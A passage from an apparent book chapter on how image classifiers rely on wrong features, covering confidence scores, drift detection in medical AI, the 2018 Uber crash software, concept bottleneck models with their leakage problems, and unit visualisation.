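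The choice of healthy patients for a test set can also hide a wrong feature. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared five models that look for bowel injuries in CT scans of accident victims. Two were foundation models. MedCLIP, which matches images to written descriptions, had no training on these scans, and RadDINO had only a simple final stage trained on them. The other three were fully trained for the task. The researchers measured the true-negative rate (the share of patients without bowel injuries who were correctly cleared) in two groups, one with nothing wrong in the abdomen and one with injuries to the liver, spleen or kidneys.

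| Model | True-negative rate, no abdominal problem (50 patients) | True-negative rate, other organ injuries (58 patients) | Bowel injuries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadDINO | 100% | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| MedCLIP | 84.0% | 32.8% | 90.5% |
| Convolutional network | 96.0% | 55.2% | 73.8% |
| Transformer | 100% | 75.9% | 42.9% |
| Team Oxygen (competition winner) | 100% | 87.9% | 40.5% |

Both foundation models lost about 50 points. Raythatha and colleagues suggest that these models respond to general signs of damage, such as free fluid and inflammation, without identifying the injured organ. An output named "bowel injury" would then measure something closer to "abdominal injury". If the only injured people in a test set have bowel injuries, both names fit the results equally well.

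A test set's overall figure depends on how it mixes the two groups. If s is the share of uninjured bowels that belong to patients with other injuries, RadDINO's true-negative rate is

100% × (1 − s) + 50% × s

With an s of 10%, RadDINO scores 95% and the convolutional network scores 92%. With an s of 100%, they score 50% and 55%, so the ranking reverses although neither model has changed. Neither group contains any bowel injuries, so the drop can't come from a difference in how common they are.

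The comparison between foundation models and trained ones is less convincing. Raythatha and colleagues attribute the trained models' smaller drops to their training, but the two models with the smallest drops also flagged few patients of any kind and missed more than half of the bowel injuries. Team Oxygen's area under the curve was 0.64, the same as MedCLIP's, so it was no better at ranking injured patients above uninjured ones. It may have had a stricter threshold. The 50 patients with no abdominal problem also came from the training data, which could have inflated the figures in the first column for the models trained on it. MedCLIP was not trained on that data, and its rate still fell by 51 points.

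### Confidence comes from the same features

In the two-hospital example, the classifier calculates its verdict and its confidence from the same feature, so a wrong feature affects both. Larger networks have more features, but their confidence usually comes from the same features as their verdict. The standard measure of confidence is the largest output of softmax, a function that turns a network's final numbers into positive values that add up to 1.

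Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested whether nine confidence scores could catch a classifier's mistakes on skin photographs, chest X-rays, lung scans and microscope images. They use "silent failure" more narrowly, to mean a wrong prediction made with high confidence. The first hospital has 100 such failures per 1,000 patients, as a stated confidence of 90% implies. The feature's name is wrong for all 1,000 patients, including the 900 the classifier gets right.

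Some images were made brighter to imitate a change in lighting or equipment, one of the causes of changed feature values. Brightening a photograph of a malignant mole made the mole look lighter and smoother, like the benign moles in the training data. Brightening a lung scan reduced the contrast between a malignant nodule and its background, which made the nodule look benign too. Both changes led to silent failures.

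Another of their examples resembles the case of the second hospital. Some malignant moles from a New York cancer centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and the network's features grouped them with the benign ones. ConfidNet, an extension to the classifier that learns to estimate whether its prediction is correct, still gave high confidence to some of these mistakes. Plain softmax gave low confidence to a wrong prediction on a different image from an unfamiliar clinic, which flagged the error, but a method called DeepGamblers gave the same prediction high confidence.

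To compare the scores overall, Bungert and colleagues ranked the predictions from most to least confident. They calculated the error rate for the most confident prediction, then for the top two, the top three and so on, and averaged these rates. A good score ranks the errors last, which keeps this average low. In the second hospital all predictions have the same confidence, so their order is arbitrary and the average is about 35%, the overall error rate.

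On skin photographs similar to the training images, the average was 0.5% with plain softmax. On types of lesion that the group had left out of the training data, it was 49.3% with softmax and between 45.5% and 51.1% with the other eight scores. Some of these unfamiliar benign lesions had the rough surface and irregular shape of malignant lesions in the training data. None of the nine scores reliably prevented silent failures. The best score overall was the average softmax output of several runs with random parts of the network switched off, but it improved only slightly on plain softmax. Bernhardt et al., in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, had already found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax on six medical datasets, even without a change between training and test images.

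Later studies have had similar results. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. The area under the curve fell by 7 to 13 points, and the mean confidence of wrong predictions was between 0.70 and 0.83. The network that was better at detecting a collapsed lung in the first system's X-rays did worse than the other network on the second system's.

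Zhang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a common way of correcting confidence. It divides the network's output by a constant T before the output is converted to a probability, with T chosen to make the probabilities fit known cases. At the first hospital the networks' confidence was slightly too low, so the best T was below 1. With a T of 0.746, a probability of 0.73 becomes 0.79. When they kept the same T for the second hospital's images, the mean confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and disease, to between 0.74 and 0.86. A standard measure of average calibration barely changed, so someone who checked only that measure would have missed the increase.

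Confidence helps identify some errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. They measured confidence as the distance between the output and the threshold for flagging a disease. This distance separated correct flags from false ones with an area under the curve of 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, which is a real improvement but still leaves a doctor with many confident mistakes.

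The same experiment shows that a network can have a good summary score even when its threshold is useless. At Stanford, the network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above others fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.83. But with the threshold from the original hospital, it detected only about 1 of 121 such cases, compared with 42% of cases at that hospital.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the classifier's decision. Wrong flags usually had heatmaps centred on the chest, just as correct ones did. Adding the heatmap information to a confidence-based error detector set up at the original hospital never raised the detector's area under the curve by more than 0.011. A heatmap might not help with the mole classifier either, since a size detector and a border detector could both respond to the lesion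 and its edge.

Another approach is to alter each image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models missed more disease in images whose predictions were sensitive to such alterations, even when the models' confidence was high. This can find errors that confidence scores don't reveal, but it probably wouldn't detect the wrong feature in the two hospitals, because a large mole stays large when someone rotates the photograph or dims it a little.

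### Tests for changed features

Staff can also monitor drift by comparing the features or outputs from recent patients with those from earlier ones, which requires no diagnoses. One method is to train a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, which it can do only if something has changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* compared three methods on photographs of the retina, with simulated changes in image quality and in the patients' sex, ethnicity and other illnesses. The second-classifier method performed best across a wide range of changes.

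Comparing the feature's firing rates at the two hospitals would quickly detect the change. With 100 patients from each, chance typically produces a difference of about 7 percentage points, and the actual difference is 25. But this test would also flag the screening clinic, where accuracy is still 90%. The test can also miss a harmful change. If half of the lesions at a third hospital were malignant, and 70% of the malignant lesions and 30% of the benign ones were large, the feature would fire at its usual rate of 50% while accuracy fell to 70%.

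Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, demonstrated the difference between a detectable change and a harmful one in two chest X-ray classifiers. Each network turns an image into 1,024 features, written together as h, and calculates its outputs as

z = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed weights and constants. With only five outputs of interest, there are many ways to change the features without affecting any of them. For example, if an output is the sum of two features, then values of 3 and 2 give the same output as 4 and 1. The researchers made changes of this kind in six tests. A monitor that compared a summary of the features raised an alarm in all six, and one that compared the outputs raised none. The outputs were the same, so none of the six feature alarms indicated any loss of accuracy.

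They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, blur and rotation. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). In the two-hospital example, this score rises from 0.09 to 0.29. Three signals based on outputs predicted the rise in the Brier score better than simple baselines did, but the feature signals were not reliably better than predicting the average harm seen in training.

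Monitoring the outputs isn't always better. When the group measured harm by the loss in area under the curve instead, a feature signal ranked best. Neither classifier had met the quality standard that the researchers set in advance, so the rankings might also differ for better models. The second hospital and the screening clinic have identical outputs and identical values of the one feature, so none of these monitors could distinguish them.

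### How one wrong value spreads

In a system with several stages, a wrong intermediate value can also make later stages discard correct information. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving software had computed.

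The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". This class was an intermediate feature that a later stage used to predict where the object would go. The software generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its previously detected positions) to predict a path.

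When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. That left only the current position, and a single position contains no information about speed or direction. An object classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. The woman's class changed repeatedly as she walked across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Object class | Predicted path |
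|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

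The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and a test that checked only for detection would have counted this as a success. Her recorded positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, but each time the software changed her class, it stopped using the earlier positions to predict her path. Even when it classed her as a bicycle, which was partly right, it predicted the wrong path because it assumed that a bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

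The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her. According to the NTSB, the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The software was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because of a mobile phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. But the operator was there to catch this kind of error, and the software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

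Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. We can't tell from this how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped by itself, because the new version also classified her correctly and included other changes.

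## Networks trained to predict named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named properties, known as concepts, and then computes the class label from those predictions alone. A person who notices a wrong prediction in time may be able to correct it before it affects the output. A concept such as "has bone spurs" is a target property, and the network's prediction of it is a feature. People label the concepts in the training images, so designers can train and test each feature against the property in its name. No independent record exists of what a mole's border score should be. The concept predictions also determine the output, unlike the asymmetry and border scores in the network of Kotla and colleagues, which had no effect on the diagnosis.

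### Correcting a concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on two image datasets. One contains 36,369 knee X-rays, which the network grades for arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for properties such as wing colour and beak shape.

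Let x be an image, c its true concept values and y its class label. The concept stage, g, turns the image into predicted concepts, and the label stage, f, turns those into a predicted label, f(g(x)). L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the label, and Σ adds them up over the training images. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

| Training | Concept stage | Label stage |
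|---|---|---|
| Independent | g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c) | f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Same as above, then fixed | f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | g and f together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | Same formula, same time |

In independent training, the label stage learns from the true concept values, although it receives predicted values in use. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of an already trained concept stage. Joint training also adjusts the concept stage to reduce errors in the class label, and λ sets the weight given to concept accuracy relative to label accuracy.

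The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the sequential and joint models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, and an ordinary network had 0.441. On the birds, the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%.

To correct a concept, a person replaces its predicted value and runs the label stage again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by inserting the recorded values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained with a λ of only 0.01, inserting the true values slightly increased the error. They attributed this to the model's predicted concepts matching the true ones less well. However, correct information can make a model worse even when every predicted concept is right.

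### An example of leakage

Suppose a set of photographs contains two equally common classes of bird, A and B, and all the birds have wings. For the concept "has wings", a network outputs 0.95 on class A and 0.85 on class B, perhaps because class A birds more often have their wings spread. Both outputs round to yes, so concept accuracy is 100%. The label stage can also get every class right by assigning A to outputs above 0.90 and B to outputs below it. A classifier that received only the true concept values would be right half the time, because those values are the same for both classes.

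If a person corrects every value to 1, all the birds are above 0.90, so the label stage classifies them all as A and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

This is leakage: a predicted concept carries information beyond what the true concept value contains. The wing feature lacks specificity, because it varies while the target property stays the same. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as surplus accuracy:

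Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

In the example, Λ is 1 − 0.5, or 50 percentage points. This measure is easy to interpret but can miss leakage. If the true concepts completely determine the class label, the best possible accuracy is 100%, and Λ is zero whatever else the predicted values contain.

Mutual information doesn't have this limit. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms of leakage. If C_i is the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i its predicted value and Y the class label, there is concept-task leakage when

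I(Ĉ_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)

and inter-concept leakage when, for some other concept j,

I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)

The true wing value gives 0 bits about the class, but the predicted one gives 1 bit, and this extra bit is concept-task leakage. If all class A birds also have hooked beaks and all class B birds have straight ones, the predicted wing value also gives 1 bit about the beak. Someone who corrects the wing value then unknowingly erases information about the beak. Researchers can only estimate these quantities, which is difficult when a model represents each concept by many numbers.

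### The experiments of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training models on the knee X-rays, each with only one of the ten concepts in its bottleneck. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. A model that passes on only the concept shouldn't do much better than that predictor.

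| Source of the concept values | Typical error with one concept, in grades | With all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the severity of arthritis almost as accurately with one concept as with ten. With one of the concepts, its error was 0.44, although the lowest error possible from that concept's true value alone was 0.80. The model's single number must therefore have contained a good deal of information about severity besides the concept it was named after.

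Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, since the other two methods train the concept stage without using the label. Their figures suggest that joint training isn't the only cause, because the sequential model also beat the true values on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09 grades, and tied on the tenth.

They also made heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each bird concept. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they did not pick out the leg, even with independent training. The researchers acknowledged that heatmaps may be a poor tool for this. The labels may also explain these results. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the concept values that most birds of that species had. A network can therefore get "leg colour" right by recognising the species from its head, even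 when a branch hides the legs.

Shortly afterwards, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that sequential training leaks too. They trained a concept stage to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image. A label stage then used the two predicted probabilities to classify each digit as odd or even. With the true concepts it would have been right 50% of the time, by chance, but with the predicted probabilities it was right 69% of the time.

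The probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else. This distance varies even among images that are not 4s, so the probability partly reflects where each image lies relative to the others, and the label stage can use that information. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless random concepts, and it grew as they added more.

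In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model predicted only two of them. If both are true the label is "yes", if neither is true it is "no", and if only one is true it depends on the missing concept. Half of the "yes" cases therefore have two true known concepts and half have one, while half of the "no" cases have one and half have none. A random "yes" case has more true known concepts than a random "no" case three quarters of the time and ties otherwise. Counting ties as half, the best possible area under the curve from these two concepts alone is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two predicted concepts contained information about the missing third.

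To fix this, Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare, unnamed number for whatever was missing, but it did not reliably pick up the third concept, and the named numbers still leaked. Removing correlations between the concepts didn't stop leakage either, because two uncorrelated quantities can still be related. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² have a correlation of zero, although x determines x² exactly.

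### Why training allows leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss trains each number to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a number could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

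Researchers used computer-generated pictures, for which every property is on record, to test whether a model's concept numbers carry information beyond the named concepts. In one set, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concept list left out the floor colour, wall colour and orientation. The researchers measured how much of the uncertainty about these properties the concept numbers removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. For the two colours, this was 18.1%, compared with 45.5% for an ordinary network's internal numbers. For orientation, the figures were 20.6% and 42.7%. The concept loss had therefore cut the extra information by more than half, but a lot remained, even about orientation, which is irrelevant to the task. On photographs of birds, the figure was 3.8% for both kinds of network, so the concept loss made no difference.

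In some newer models, the arithmetic can make the choice of concepts irrelevant. To avoid the cost of human labels, designers often take the concept names from a language model and the concept values from a network that matches images with text. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that both stages of many such models only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. If h is the list of numbers that a network has computed from the image, the output is

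W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h

where W_c produces the concept scores and W_f the label scores. The product of the two sets of weights is just another set of weights. Suppose h contains two numbers, a and b, and the best score for some class is 3a + b. If the concept scores are p = a + b and q = a − b, the label stage can compute 2p + q. If a designer chooses other concepts, so that p = a + 2b and q = a, it can compute 0.5p + 2.5q. Both equal 3a + b, whatever p and q are called.

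Tapli and colleagues tested models of this kind on photographs from 100 categories. The models were still right more than 85% of the time when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. McDermott's remedy of replacing a name with a meaningless one would not have changed these classifiers' accuracy, even if the designers had then retrained them on the new names.

To fix this, the researchers added a step inside the concept stage that sets negative values to zero, so that the two stages no longer collapse into one. Accuracy was then about 85% with relevant concepts and about 60% with random ones. The choice of concepts now matters, but 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the repaired model can evidently still learn a lot from predictions of meaningless concepts.

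### Robots with a known rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from its concept labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers and found that 72 used the same set of bird photographs, in which some labels are wrong or missing. They therefore generated pictures of two fictional types of robot, Glorps and Drents, with a known rule that relates body parts to type.

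The study compared four designs. The standard model represents each concept with one number, the concept embedding model (CEM) with a list of numbers, and ProbCBM with a probability distribution. The energy-based model (ECBM) scores how well the concepts and the label fit together. Each design was trained on several concept lists, including the seven concepts in the true rule, a list of 12 that annotators might compile from a sample of robots, and the same 12 with labels assigned by a machine. The table gives accuracy before and after all the uncertain concepts were corrected using the dataset's own labels. An ordinary network was 88% accurate.

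| Design | Concepts in the true rule | Annotators' list | Annotators' list, machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% | 71.9% → 53.6% |
| CEM | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 82.1% → 73.8% |
| ECBM | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% | 83.8% → 72.9% |

Correcting the concepts made every design more accurate than the ordinary network when the list had the right concepts, but none was more accurate with the annotators' list. The annotators had seen only six of the ten types of foot, and a person can't correct a concept that isn't on the list. The other four types appeared on 40% of the test robots. After every correction, the standard model was right about 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest.

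With machine labels, correction reduced the standard model's accuracy almost to chance. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own predictions to yes or no. Rounding didn't change any of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models had relied on the exact values. The same test would reveal this problem in the wing detector, since 0.95 and 0.85 both round to 1.

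A value of 0.55 for a blurred foot reflects real uncertainty, and rounding removes that too, so the rounding test alone doesn't prove leakage. But if rounding had removed only real uncertainty, correct labels should have more than made up for the loss. They did for the concepts in the true rule, but not for the machine-labelled ones. The CEM seems immune, but only about 5% of its robots needed a correction.

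Corrections came from either a simulated expert or a language model, each of which answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's answers recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring to the standard model, while the language model's answers recovered only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly across concepts, but the language model was guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A reviewer's average accuracy, like a classifier's, can therefore be uninformative.

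Their other benchmark shows the design at its best. The task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku is valid, and the 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. This list is complete, since a board is valid exactly when all 27 are true. The models could refer uncertain boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The standard model handled 79.8% of the boards itself, and an ordinary network handled 2.6%.

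Small error rates for individual concepts add up across a board. If each of a board's 27 concepts is independently wrong 1% of the time, 24% of boards (1 − 0.99²⁷) have at least one wrong concept. At a 3% error rate, 56% do. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the pictures blurrier, each concept detector became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with a wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. On the blurrier pictures, the standard model handled 58.8% of boards by itself.

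### Repairs and their cost

The simplest fix is to round each predicted concept to yes or no before it reaches the label stage. This works for the wing detector, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal more about an image than expected. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 kinds of image, whatever the questions are.

Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise the extra information during training. They represent each concept by a number z and add a penalty proportional to (z − 3)² when the concept is present and (z + 3)² when it is absent. If z is the log-odds of the concept, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability, the wing probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 become 2.94 and 1.73, with penalties of 0.003 and 1.6. Training therefore pushes both towards 3, and the difference between the classes disappears. The targets also set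 the values used for corrections, so a person who answers "present" sets z to 3. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, a certain "yes" would have meant infinite log-odds, so they used the 95th percentile of the values seen in training.

The next table compares the standard model with the strictest version of the penalty. Leakage is the information that the concept numbers give about unlisted, task-related properties beyond what the true concepts reveal, expressed as a share of the uncertainty about those properties.

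| Images | Leakage | Accuracy on the class label |
|---|---|---|
| Generated objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Generated shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

On generated images, the penalty removed the leakage and most of the accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard this as a loss, which is reasonable because models that rounded their concepts also scored only 24% and 30% on these images. That is probably about as much as the listed concepts can support, and the standard model's near-perfect score came from something other than those concepts. On everyday photographs, the penalty hardly reduced leakage at all, so it is least effective on the kind of image that most classifiers handle.

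Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts can influence which class labels. They used small pictures of ten equally common types of clothing and accessory, with concepts such as "tops" and "shoes" that sort them into six groups. The true concepts can't distinguish types within a group, such as the T-shirts, pullovers and shirts in "tops", so a classifier that uses only them can get at most one type per group right, or 60% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 91.2%, about 31 points above that limit, but its accuracy fell to 60% as people corrected its concept predictions. When the researchers let each type depend only on its own group's concept, accuracy was 57.1%, with no surplus over the limit. The standard model could use its predicted value for "shoes" to help tell a shirt from a pullover, and the restriction prevents this.

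A clothing classifier that can't tell a shirt from a pullover is of limited use, so Kalampalikis and colleagues offer an optional side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that goes directly to the label stage. With it, accuracy returned to 92.4%. They switch the channel off at random during training to keep the model from relying on it too much.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's June 2026 paper argues from this trade-off that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which properties will matter. With an incomplete list, a model can't be accurate without leakage, and people are unlikely to use an inaccurate model however clear its reasoning.

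Leakage is benign, in this account, if it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the model's numbers that a correction leaves alone. Sufficiency means that R keeps everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

Localisation means that the label-related information about each concept is in the part that a correction changes. In the wing example, a model could give "has wings" the same value for both classes and store the difference between A and B in a separate, unnamed number. Correcting the "has wings" value to 1 would then leave that difference intact.

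To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training loss that measures the error in the class label when all the concepts have their true values. The main experiment used only 22 of the bird concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with no side channel. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The model with the side channel also became more accurate as people corrected its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both, about as many as two independently trained models shared. Without the extra loss term, only 2.0 were the same.

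These results refute the general claim that leakage makes correction useless, but they are a less convincing defence of the model's explanations. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute together, and a gap of 26 points in accuracy suggests that they contribute a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would be much less accurate and explain no more. That is fair if users know the explanation is partial, but a doctor who reads only the named concepts couldn't tell that the diagnosis came mostly from the unnamed numbers.

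The unnamed numbers may also let the network rely on proxies again. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% wrong and the joint concept bottleneck model 48.2%. The bottleneck model did better because many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appeared on many backgrounds during training. The unnamed numbers don't have this protection. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

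### Corrections that do harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026) that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, don't guarantee that corrections help. A correction can increase the average error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

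A label stage can come to depend on the concept stage's mistakes. Suppose a model computes a severity grade by adding the value for "bone spurs" to an unnamed number. On some X-rays with spurs, it wrongly predicts 0 for the concept, but the unnamed number is 1, so the model still gives the correct grade of 1. If a doctor notices the spurs and changes the 0 to 1, the unnamed number stays at 1 and the grade becomes 2, which is wrong.

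Correcting only some of a model's mistakes can also make its grade less accurate, even if the model has no unnamed numbers. Suppose the grade is the sum of "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint", whose true values are 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0 and 1. The two mistakes cancel, so the grade is correct. If the doctor corrects only the spurs, the grade rises to 2, and correcting both returns it to 1. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term covers only the case in which every concept is correct, but few doctors would check a hundred concepts for each patient.

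Verghese and colleagues therefore added another term, which penalises any increase in error when one more concept is corrected:

average of max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

They tested the new loss term on the birds with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders for each model. With only the loss term for complete correction, models did slightly better after all 50 corrections than before any. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. The new term reduced that share to 51.4%, while accuracy on the class label stayed at about 78%. These increases in error were more common when the concept list left out more of what distinguishes the species.

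The harm was usually small. At its worst point during the corrections, the loss had risen by an average of 0.0054 in models trained with the earlier term alone and 0.0004 in models trained with both. In models trained with neither term, the loss was an average of 0.0198 higher after all 50 corrections. Because these figures are averages over many birds, they can include some images on which a person's correct answer turned a correct label into a wrong one.

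## Naming a network's own features after training

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the features before training and label the images to match. Most image networks have no features named in advance. Engineers train them only to predict the class label, and training adjusts their internal features in whatever way helps with that prediction. Researchers then search the trained network for units that respond to something recognisable, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels. A unit can be a single neuron, a channel (a whole feature map averaged into one number), or a weighted sum of several neurons.

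Unlike a border score, which starts with a formula someone wrote to measure borders, a unit has no target property until someone proposes a name for it. The name is a guess based on how the unit behaves on some set of pictures, so it depends heavily on which pictures people look at.

### The photographs that excite a unit most

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, rank them by the unit's value and look at the top few, often nine. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has 1.2 million photographs, so nine is fewer than one in 100,000.

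Suppose researchers name a unit after the nine photographs in a collection that activate it most. The unit has a value of 10 for bicycle wheels, 9 for clock faces and 5 for dinner plates. If the collection contains nine good photographs of wheels, the unit gets the name "wheel", although clocks activate it almost as much. Looking further down the ranking won't reveal the response to clocks if the collection has none. The nine photographs also don't show whether the unit responds to the spokes, the round outline or the rest of the bicycle, since these nearly always appear together.

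What people learn from the images that excite a unit most applies less well to images that excite it less. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) gave a program the images that excited a unit most and had it choose which of two other images also excited the unit. The program became less accurate as the researchers chose test images that excited the unit less strongly.

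### Synthesising an image

Instead of searching for a photograph, a program can make a picture that excites the unit as much as possible. This is activation maximisation, and the result is known as a feature visualisation. The program usually starts from random noise and repeats one small step many times:

new x = x + η × (gradient of f at x)

Here x is the picture, f(x) is the unit's value for it, and η is a small step size. For each pixel, the gradient measures how much f would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The program brightens the pixels where this would raise f and darkens those where it would lower f. (Vondrick and colleagues first tried to rebuild pictures from HOG in a similar way, but they were trying to match a given value rather than reach the highest one.) Researchers typically add penalties that make the picture look more natural, so some of what people see in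 it comes from the penalties.

The main argument for synthesised pictures is that they can separate things that occur together in photographs. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include dogs' faces. If a unit responds only to eyes, a picture synthesised to activate it should contain eyes and no face.

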